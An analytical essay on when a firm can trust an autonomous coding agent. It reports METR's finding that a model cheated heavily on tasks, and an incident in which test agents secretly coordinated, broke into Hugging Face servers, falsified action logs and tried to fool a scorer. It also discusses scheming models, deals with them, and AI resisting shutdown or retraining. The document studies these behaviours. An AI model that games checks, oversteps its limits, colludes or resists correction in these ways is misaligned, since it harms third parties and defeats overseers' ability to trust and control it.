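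Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once has no later decisions to trust. They want theorems that satisfy what they call the Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a truster who can't predict what the other party will do. The firm is such a truster, since it wouldn't need the agent if it could predict every patch.

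Another of their theorems comes closer. The agent knows the rule its later self will use to decide, but not what it will choose. The proof needs stronger assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes only one response. Another is that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as well as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this assumption almost violates the principle. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

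A realistic theorem of this kind would help with the calculation about 300 patches, which assumes that the future resembles the past. If the firm could show that the agent would keep the properties that produced its good record, it would have a reason to expect similar behavior in the future, even from an intelligent agent. But the theorems don't show that those properties are good, and an agent intent on betrayal might preserve that intention just as reliably. They also don't show that an agent built on a language model makes decisions in the way they require. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 description of his research plans, Demski says this work has a long way to go before it can offer concrete advice that isn't already obvious.

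His later work tries to make the models more realistic. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, whereas the earlier work treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always succeeds. MATS's later page on Demski describes a model with two reasoners that have limited computing power and learn over time. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

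Demski and Anson Berns are studying this question using a philosophical theory of when to defer to someone else's judgement, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies to AI safety. In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski says they did much of the mathematics with AI models and checked it with proof-checking software. Several times, he found large gaps between what the AI claimed and what the software had verified. He also warns that the software can't tell a good model of the world from a bad one, and that their own ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. This matters for trust because an agent may behave differently once people have decided to trust it.

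### Which evidence counts

The table shows how much each kind of evidence would tell the firm under the four views of trust.

| Evidence | Task definition | Repeated-play definition | Trust as reduced checking | Reliance-only view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 good patches, all of them read | Strong if later work is similar | Weak, since a careful betrayer would have the same record | A reason to read fewer patches | Strong evidence of reliability |
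| Trials where betrayal would pay and seems safe | Useful as a test of unread work | Strong if the agent takes them for real work | Helps show how few patches the firm can safely read | Evidence of reliability, not of goodwill |
| Accurate confidence when nothing depends on it | Strong only if the agent has no stake in the answer | Weak | Helps decide which patches to read, with the same caveat | Evidence of reliability in similar conditions |
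| Accurate confidence when it decides who does the work | Strong | Moderate, since the agent may save its bluffs for important tasks | A better guide to which patches to read | Stronger evidence of reliability |
| What the agent or vendor could gain or lose by betrayal | Counts if it changes the chance of success | Central | Helps set the lowest safe rate of checking | Counts towards predicting both, and towards judging the vendor's motives |
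| The number of patches merged unread | Doesn't count | Shows how exposed the firm is | Measures trust, if the agent's record is the reason | Measures reliance |
| The vendor's contract and past conduct | Counts if it changes the chance of failure or the harm | Strong for the vendor, weaker for the agent | Counts if it gives the firm a reason to check less | Central, because people can trust the vendor |
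| A proof that the agent will keep certain properties | Supports the assumption that the future resembles the past | Strong if those properties rule out betrayal | A reason to check less | Evidence of reliability |

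## Whether long autonomous jobs can still be judged as tasks

The task definition of trust needs a rule for what counts as success. People rarely argue about this rule for a single bug fix, where it is short, but for longer work the choice of rule can greatly affect the result. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

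Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. The table shows how its success rate depends on the scoring rule, and how the same rules changed METR's estimate.

| How cheating counts | What the score measures | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | Solving the task within the rules | 30% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
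| Not at all | Success in the attempts without cheating | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Getting a pass by any means | 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far outside the range of the test, whose tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

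METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, and a firm hiring a coding agent would want the same rule, because an agent that deletes the test hasn't fixed the bug. But someone has to decide what counts as cheating before measuring a success rate. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the success rate may not hold for a firm that words its requests differently.

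Even METR's strict rule counts honest failures and cheating the same way, but the firm needs to know how often each happens. An agent that fails honestly leaves the bug unfixed, while one that cheats hands over a patch that looks finished. Take the earlier figures, with a fix worth 100, an engineer who costs 40 and an agent that costs 10. Suppose an honest failure does no further harm, but a patch that only appears to work does 200 of damage. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise admits failure is worth 80 − 10 = 70, more than the engineer's 60. If half of its failures are disguised as successes, it is worth 80 − 20 − 10 = 50, and the firm should keep the engineer, even though both agents score 80% under METR's rule. The task definition can account for this difference if it includes a separate probability for each kind of failure.

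### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to use it to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

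Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents working on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

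The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of their motives. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned gaining access to the scorer or information about it, and this was the main motive for about 60.

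These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions online, which it describes as a primary driver of the incident.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The attack therefore didn't improve their scores.

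The agents often recognised that they were going too far. One carried on after reasoning that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part, and a third wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using its stolen access. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

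### Writing the limits into the task

Defenders of the task definition would say that these agents failed their task, which was to retrieve a flag using one weakness while leaving everything outside the test machine alone. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has failed, even if it retrieves the flag. On this view, OpenAI doesn't need to ask whether the agents betrayed anyone to conclude that it shouldn't trust them with such tasks. This is still contractual trust, but with a contract under which success also depends on limits and side effects.

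The incident gives this position some support. The instructions limited the methods agents could use, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so a missing rule wasn't the main problem and more prohibitions might not have changed much.

But OpenAI's scoring didn't check whether agents kept to the limit on method. An agent that cheated to get a flag would have passed, so its success rate would have measured performance on a less restrictive task than the one in its instructions. Anyone who writes limits into a task also has to check that the agent followed them, which is much harder than comparing two strings.

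After the incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning so that it could intervene sooner when they misbehave. A defender of the task definition can welcome this monitoring because it checks both the result and how the agent gets it.

Longer jobs make such a contract harder to keep. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities to overstep during a job and resists each one with probability 99.9%. Its chance of finishing without overstepping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to resist each opportunity about 99.995% of the time.

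This calculation assumes constant risk and independent choices, and neither assumption was true at OpenAI. Some agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on a task, so their conduct in the first hour was a poor guide to their conduct on the third day. They also influenced one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If the firm runs several coding agents in one repository, it can't estimate the risk by testing each one alone.

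### Choices that nobody wrote down

Critics of the task definition say that no contract can cover every choice in a long job. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws on theories of organisation in which people delegate because they can't manage every part of an activity themselves. They give someone else discretion, losing some control but gaining that person's expertise. A firm that settled every choice in advance would be doing much of the work it wanted the agent to do.

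In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent. One refused, saying this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that refused had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the group. It drew a line between breaking into a company's servers and sending a researcher a misleading email, and nobody could have predicted that from reading its instructions.

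A defender can add a general clause, such as "do nothing that the firm would object to". This covers every choice, but somebody has to judge whether the firm would object to each doubtful action. The probability of success then becomes largely an estimate of the agent's judgement, which is what the critics mean by trust in its discretion, so the two sides disagree mostly about words. In practice, an automatic scorer can't make this estimate, so people who know what the firm cares about have to read through what the agent did, including the parts that caused no trouble.

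Mateescu proposes, but doesn't test, five conditions for legitimate delegation instead of a single measure of success. Users should authorise what the agent does and be able to withdraw that authority. The agent's powers should have clear limits, and users should be able to reconstruct what it did and why. They should also be able to interrupt or reverse its work, and should keep the skills they need to supervise it. The last condition matters for the year of work because engineers who haven't read a patch in eight months may be poor judges of a new one.

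Users may also find out what they wanted only after the agent has acted. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday jobs and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5. In one job, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without asking first. Trust averaged 3.10 for this job and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. When students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the average was 4.65 for the email job and 2.85 or less for the others. All 20 said the missing confirmation step was the riskiest part.

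The job description included sending the email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out. The agent had kept to the contract, so the students' complaint was partly about the contract itself. The researchers call this delegation regret, which is regret that the agent acted at all, even if it acted competently.

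The students were much more relaxed about a higher-stakes job, in which the agent identified the right version of an assignment to submit but left the last step to them, so high stakes alone don't explain the result. The email was both irreversible and visible to someone else. The researchers suspect that this combination made the difference, though they say their design can't separate the two factors. The students also rated the email job as less successful than the others, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30, so some of the lost trust may have been due to the quality of the agent's work.

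A defender can reply that the students should have asked to see the email first. This is a good rule for emails, and 13 of the 20 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. But a firm that required approval for every irreversible action over a year of work would be dividing the job into many short, supervised tasks. This would be safer, but the firm would have to pay engineers to read the requests, and if there were too many, the engineers might start approving them all unread. The firm can reduce the number by deciding in advance which actions need approval, but it would then be relying on the agent's discretion for the rest.

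### Betrayal or a score pursued too far?

Some of what the agents did looks like betrayal in the repeated-play sense. OpenAI had given them access to shared tools and turned off some of its usual safeguards, which exposed it to harm if they misused that access. The agents were also strategic, at least towards a scorer they had imagined, because they adapted their conduct to what they expected it to see. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, although all those the investigators found were small trials.

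But the agents showed little sign of wanting to deceive people. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and they wrote down their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the test. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, but it had never entrusted the agents with anything, so the attack did not betray its trust as it would have betrayed a partner's.

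Pursuit of a score explains most of this, but not all. Some agents ran experiments that could only help the others and might end their own chances of passing. Many of them had little to lose because they were nearly out of time or believed they had already spoiled their own results. But one gave up a very large remaining budget after the others urged it to. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to take part. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, and lists the adoption of other agents' goals as a separate cause.

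Repeated play still helps explain why the situation was dangerous, even if nobody was betrayed. The wholesaler's condition for honesty was δ ≥ 1 − R/T, where R is what he earns from an honest round and T is what he earns by cheating. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing by working honestly, so R is 0 and the minimum δ is 1. No realistic prospect of future rounds would make honesty the better choice. More checking doesn't help either, because when R is 0, the formula for imperfect detection also gives a minimum of 1, however likely the truster is to notice cheating. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that the agents gave any weight to future rounds. But it fits the way they put their effort into defeating the check when they expected the scorer to check their methods.

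The remedy is to reward honesty. OpenAI describes the tasks as having no "safe exit". If an agent could earn some credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, R would be above 0. The firm could do the same for its coding agent by treating "I couldn't fix this" as a respectable result and not judging the agent only by how many bugs it closes.

### What to test beforehand

If the agents were pursuing a score too hard, the most useful test would have been to give them impossible tasks on purpose and measure how often they gave up, how often they broke the rules, and how both rates changed when they had days to work instead of hours. OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to break into an internal server to get online. In late June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents in an ExploitGym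 run that were using the same server to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A test for betrayal should vary what the agents expect people to notice. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of such an incident should ask, among other things, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues looked for deception, but their agreement with OpenAI left out the second question. Answering it would take new experiments, because agents that rarely tried to hide from people in July might hide if they expected people to stop them.

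A fall in cheating would also mean different things under the two definitions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. (OpenAI could review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) If future models showed far less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Under the task definition, a firm whose agent stops deleting tests can raise its estimate of the agent's success rate. Under the repeated-play definition, the firm first has to find out whether the agent has really stopped or is now deleting tests undetected.

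## Whether future dealings can give an AI system reason to keep faith

Suppose the firm learns that its coding agent is strategic and deletes tests only when it expects nobody to look. The firm could stop using the agent, or it could treat it as the grocer treats her wholesaler and ensure that good conduct now brings the agent something it wants later. This works between people partly because a human partner meets several conditions that are usually taken for granted, and an AI system may fail to meet any of them.

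### What repetition needs

Future dealings give a party reason to keep faith only if the party that cheats is the one that later bears the loss. A wholesaler who cheats a customer in March loses that customer's orders in April. But a coding agent may run as a separate copy for each bug, and its vendor may replace the underlying model within the year. If a customer responds to a betrayal by cancelling future work, that work would have gone to other copies or a later version, so the loss matters to the agent only if it cares about them. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, think a model with unwanted goals often couldn't count on its successor to share them. Kreps's sellers, who each traded for only one round, stayed honest because they could resell a good name. A coding agent's name belongs to its vendor, so the name gives the vendor, rather than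 the agent, a reason to stay honest.

The firm can drop every copy of the agent because of what one did, which is a larger penalty than any single worker could suffer. But copies can also act together, as about 700 agents did against Hugging Face, which increases the most they could gain from a betrayal.

The agent has to know that the firm has logs and what the two of them agreed. By default, a model forgets a negotiation as soon as the conversation ends, while the humans keep the transcript. Stastny and colleagues suggest putting a summary of the deal into later prompts, or training the model on documents about it, which they think would probably work best.

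The agent must also give later payoffs enough weight, which is the condition on δ. Most people want money next month for much the same reasons they want it now. A model might pursue only a high score on its current task, and then a reward next month would carry no weight. It might pursue different goals in response to different prompts. Its developer might also retrain it between the promise and the payment, so that what the firm promised no longer serves its goals.

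In some ways, the firm can detect bad faith more easily than the grocer can. It can record every command the agent runs and put the same agent through the same situation a thousand times. But agents produce work faster than people can read it, and some of it is hard to judge at all. If a model deliberately does safety research slightly badly, its developer may not find out for years.

Finally, the agent must lose more if the relationship ends than it gains by betrayal. A human supplier who cheats risks prison and the loss of everything he owns. The agent owns nothing, and the worst the firm can do is switch it off, which will happen anyway when the next version arrives. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal penalties add little deterrence for a system that already expects its owner to shut it down, and conclude that such a system needs something to lose.

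### Giving the system something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, write about future AI systems that are about as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. They leave out today's systems, which they consider too weak because humans can turn them off. Under current law an AI system is property. A company that owns one with partly unwanted goals will want to retrain or replace it, and the system can pursue its goals only if it prevents this.

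They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems. Each side can attack or ignore the other, and shutting a system down or retraining it counts as an attack. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein think the seemingly obvious remedy, a right not to be shut down, would fail. Suppose victory over an AI system is worth 5,000 to humans, and they keep the system working for them but give it 1,500 of that. The system gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if victory is worth only 3,999, no division works, because the system needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The promise is also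 hard to believe, because humans could later take back whatever they give.

Trade is different because it makes both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce thousands of small contracts, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have made by attacking.

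That figure gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if δ is high enough. With 3 from each honest round and 5,000 from betrayal, the grocer's condition requires a δ of at least 0.9994. At 0.999, an endless series of trades is worth 3,000, so attacking yields more however long trade could continue. If the two sides trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means giving a trade a year from now about 80% of the weight of one today, after allowing for the chance that trade has stopped by then. A system that expects its owner to replace it within months would have a δ well below that. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the proposal depends on AI systems lasting a long time as well as having rights.

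Even with rights and patience, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to trade.

The case for peace also weakens as AI systems grow more powerful. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. If the AI side instead had a 95% chance of winning and war destroyed only 1%, it could expect about 94% from fighting, so humans could keep at most about 6% by agreement. Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful system would have no reason to cooperate, but they think that point is far off, because even a system that is better than people at everything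 may gain by leaving some jobs to them and spending its time on more valuable ones. To avoid hastening that point, they would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves.

### Paying a system that is still weak

Stastny and colleagues propose deals with early schemers, AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control for themselves. These deals wouldn't require new rights. A developer would offer such a system payment for revealing its goals, pointing out security holes it knows about and no longer sabotaging research. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of it would probably stay invested until people could judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

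An early AI system has few alternatives to cooperating with humans, because more capable models will soon replace it. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, if the early system cooperates, humans have a 90% chance of staying in control and later AI systems have a 10% chance of taking it. If the early system sabotages humans, their chance falls to 50%, while later systems have a 49% chance of taking control and the early system has a 1% chance.

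Suppose both sides value a share of the future in proportion to its size and get nothing if someone else takes control. The early system gains from cooperating if humans promise it more than 1.1% of the future, since 90% of 1.1% is about 1%. Humans gain if they promise less than 44%. This is a wide range for a deal, but it narrows quickly if the system doubts that humans will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will, it needs a promise of more than 11%. If it thinks the chance is below 2.5%, it needs more than humans would be willing to offer.

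### Parties that keep bargains only while it pays

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject a more ambitious kind of deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. Humans would let a young AI system grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to devote much of the universe's resources to a future humans would like. The researchers give two reasons to expect the AI to break its promise.

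The system probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. People evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation is useful among neighbours who will deal with each other again, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when cheating would benefit them. AI systems are trained by a different process, which the researchers don't expect to produce the same general dislike of cheating.

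It also would have no practical reason to keep the promise once nobody could punish it. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. For the colonists, this was the last round of the game. The grocer reached the last round by retiring, but a party can also reach it by becoming strong enough not to need the other.

A sincere promise from an AI system might not help. The MIRI researchers think a weak system and the superintelligence it becomes are best thought of as different people, and most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Even if a system could bind its later self, humans couldn't tell it apart from one that was lying or mistaken.

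One solution to this problem would be to read the other party's code. FairBot, a program designed by researchers at MIRI, does this and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round, because neither can profit by pretending. Humans can't read an AI system this way, so they can't check whether it will cooperate, and they gain nothing by persuading themselves that it is honest.

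This argument is strong against a promise that comes due after the balance of power has shifted. It also applies to Salib and Goldstein's bargain, which relies on trade staying profitable. But Stastny and colleagues already accept that a system strong enough to take over would probably ignore the offer, and the MIRI researchers allow in *If Anyone Builds It* that weaker systems may keep deals. The remaining question is what people can usefully get from a deal with a weak system before its promises become unreliable.

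### Buying only what people can check

People can avoid much of the problem by paying for things they can verify at once. If the agent tells the firm about a test it deleted in June, an engineer can confirm this in a few minutes. The firm doesn't need to trust the agent's promises, and the agent can't take the information back later. A promise never to seize control is at the other extreme, because it might look sound until the day the system broke it. Research falls in between. A developer could pay a schemer for one month of honest work and then train a replacement on that work, instead of relying on the schemer for years.

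The firm could also offer an incentive without negotiating, by announcing that any agent that correctly reports a bug as unfixable, or reveals an earlier deception, will receive a set amount of computing time to use as it likes. The agent only has to behave better because of the offer and respond to whether the firm honours it. It doesn't have to admit that it has goals of its own in order to discuss terms, or be a single consistent character that remembers agreements. The offer also avoids most of the difficulty about copies and versions, since each copy can earn its reward within one conversation.

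A standing offer requires the firm to know what the agent wants, and someone else may be able to offer more of it. If the agent wants something that costs almost nothing, withholding it until the agent cooperates may be wrong, but giving it unconditionally removes the incentive to cooperate. Rapid improvement in AI systems could also defeat the approach, because developers may have only a short period between systems they can control without paying and systems that no affordable payment would satisfy.

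### Why should an AI system believe people?

Stastny and colleagues regard human credibility as the main obstacle to deals with AI systems. An AI system can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it, and its developer can delete it, edit its memory, or train it on invented documents to give it false beliefs. A human contractor who doubts an offer can consult a lawyer, but almost everything an AI system knows about an offer comes from the people making it. A larger offer can make up for some doubt, though an implausibly large one is harder to believe.

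People who sincerely make a promise to an AI system may still have reasons to break it. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans who expect AI systems to become more powerful have an incentive to disempower those systems while they still can. A system that foresees this should discount even a sincere promise.

The proposed foundation would help, because a system would have to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company that built it. So would a record of kept promises to earlier models. The MIRI researchers think a superintelligence would break its promises, but they still insist that people should keep theirs. Around 2024, users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000. The users never paid, and the researchers object to this trick.

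A promise of immediate payment is easier to believe than a promise of payment in ten years. The firm can also make negotiating less risky for the agent. For example, it could instruct every agent to bargain as though it had hidden goals, so that bargaining wouldn't reveal whether an agent really had them.

Testing can make such offers hard to believe. An agent that has been through many trials with fake databases and fake opportunities, or has read about them, has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another trial. The firm could reserve one channel or set wording for real offers and never use it in a test. This would work only if the firm never broke this rule, since a single false offer sent this way would make all the others doubtful.

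### When predictions leave out the threat

An agent could meet every condition so far and still cheat if it didn't predict that cheating would leave it worse off. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, studies whether cooperation can last when the players' predictions come from machine learning.

In Spiegler's model, an endless line of players each move once, somewhat like successive versions of an AI system. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a player receives 1 if the next player cooperates. Each player sees only the previous player's move. A player therefore has a reason to cooperate only if doing so makes the next player more likely to cooperate.

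If players predict each other accurately, they can cooperate all the time. The chance of cooperation after a cooperative move has to exceed the chance after a defection by exactly θ, which leaves each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the gap were any larger, everyone would cooperate whatever the previous player had done, and the gap would disappear.

Spiegler then replaces accurate prediction with an algorithm that sorts situations into categories and predicts the average behaviour in each one. It chooses the categories that minimise its mean squared error plus a penalty c for every category. If it puts "after cooperation" and "after defection" in the same category, it predicts the same response to both, and players stop cooperating. With p as the share of moves that are cooperative, keeping them separate is worthwhile only if

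p(1 − p)θ² ≥ c.

The left side is small when p is close to 1, because defections are then so rare that ignoring them hardly affects the algorithm's accuracy. As players cooperate more often, the algorithm therefore gains less accuracy from keeping track of the threat that makes them cooperate.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when its cost, c, is low. A small difference in the response is then enough to motivate cooperation, but the algorithm doesn't give small differences their own category. With c = 0.04, players can cooperate up to 93% of the time if θ is 0.8, 80% if it is 0.5 and 50% if it is 0.4. Below 0.4, they can't sustain any cooperation.

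The algorithm needs more categories to preserve the incentive in each case when θ can take many values. In a slightly stricter version of the model, players with c = 0.01 can't normally sustain cooperation at more than three values of θ. As the number of possible values grows, the overall rate of cooperation falls towards zero.

Spiegler's algorithm doesn't understand the game's payoffs, whereas a language model can read a rule that states them. Spiegler also acknowledges that penalising complexity makes sense when data are limited, but his model assumes unlimited data, so he treats the penalty as a simplification. Still, the result suggests that the firm should tell an agent directly that it can lose access. If the firm has withdrawn an agent's access only twice in 10,000 jobs, an agent that learns from those records may not learn that this ever happens.

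### Signs that a bargain is working

A party to a bargain should respond to whether the other side pays, so better behaviour after an offer isn't enough to show that an agent is responding to a bargain. Honey will draw ants across a kitchen, but if someone takes it away before they arrive, they will come just as readily next time. Users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 sometimes got better answers, but the wording of the promise probably caused the improvement.

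The firm could test this with bugs that have no fix, in patches that the agent expects nobody to read. Suppose the agent deletes the failing test in 20% of these cases when it is offered no reward. The firm then promises two groups of copies a reward for honest reports, using identical words. One group sees a record of the firm paying such rewards, and the other sees a record of it failing to pay. If deletions fall to 5% in both groups, the wording of the promise caused the drop. If they fall to 5% in the first group but stay near 20% in the second, the agent is responding to the prospect of payment. The firm would need to keep its promises to both groups, and could take the bad record from another company's real conduct rather than invent one.

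The firm should also vary the size of the reward, the number of jobs remaining and the chance of detection. An agent that keeps faith because it expects future dealings should cheat more when the dealings are about to end. If it doesn't, it may be behaving well for a better reason, or it may not have understood the incentive.

Confessions are useful evidence only if someone checks them. An agent that is given computing time for each deception it reveals has a reason to invent deceptions, or to delete tests so that it can report having done so. The firm should therefore reward the agent mainly for information about earlier work and watch whether the number of new problems rises.

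These trials can show that a bargain affects an agent that still needs the firm. Because they can't reproduce the moment when the agent stops needing the firm, a good result is only weak evidence that it would keep a promise after that.
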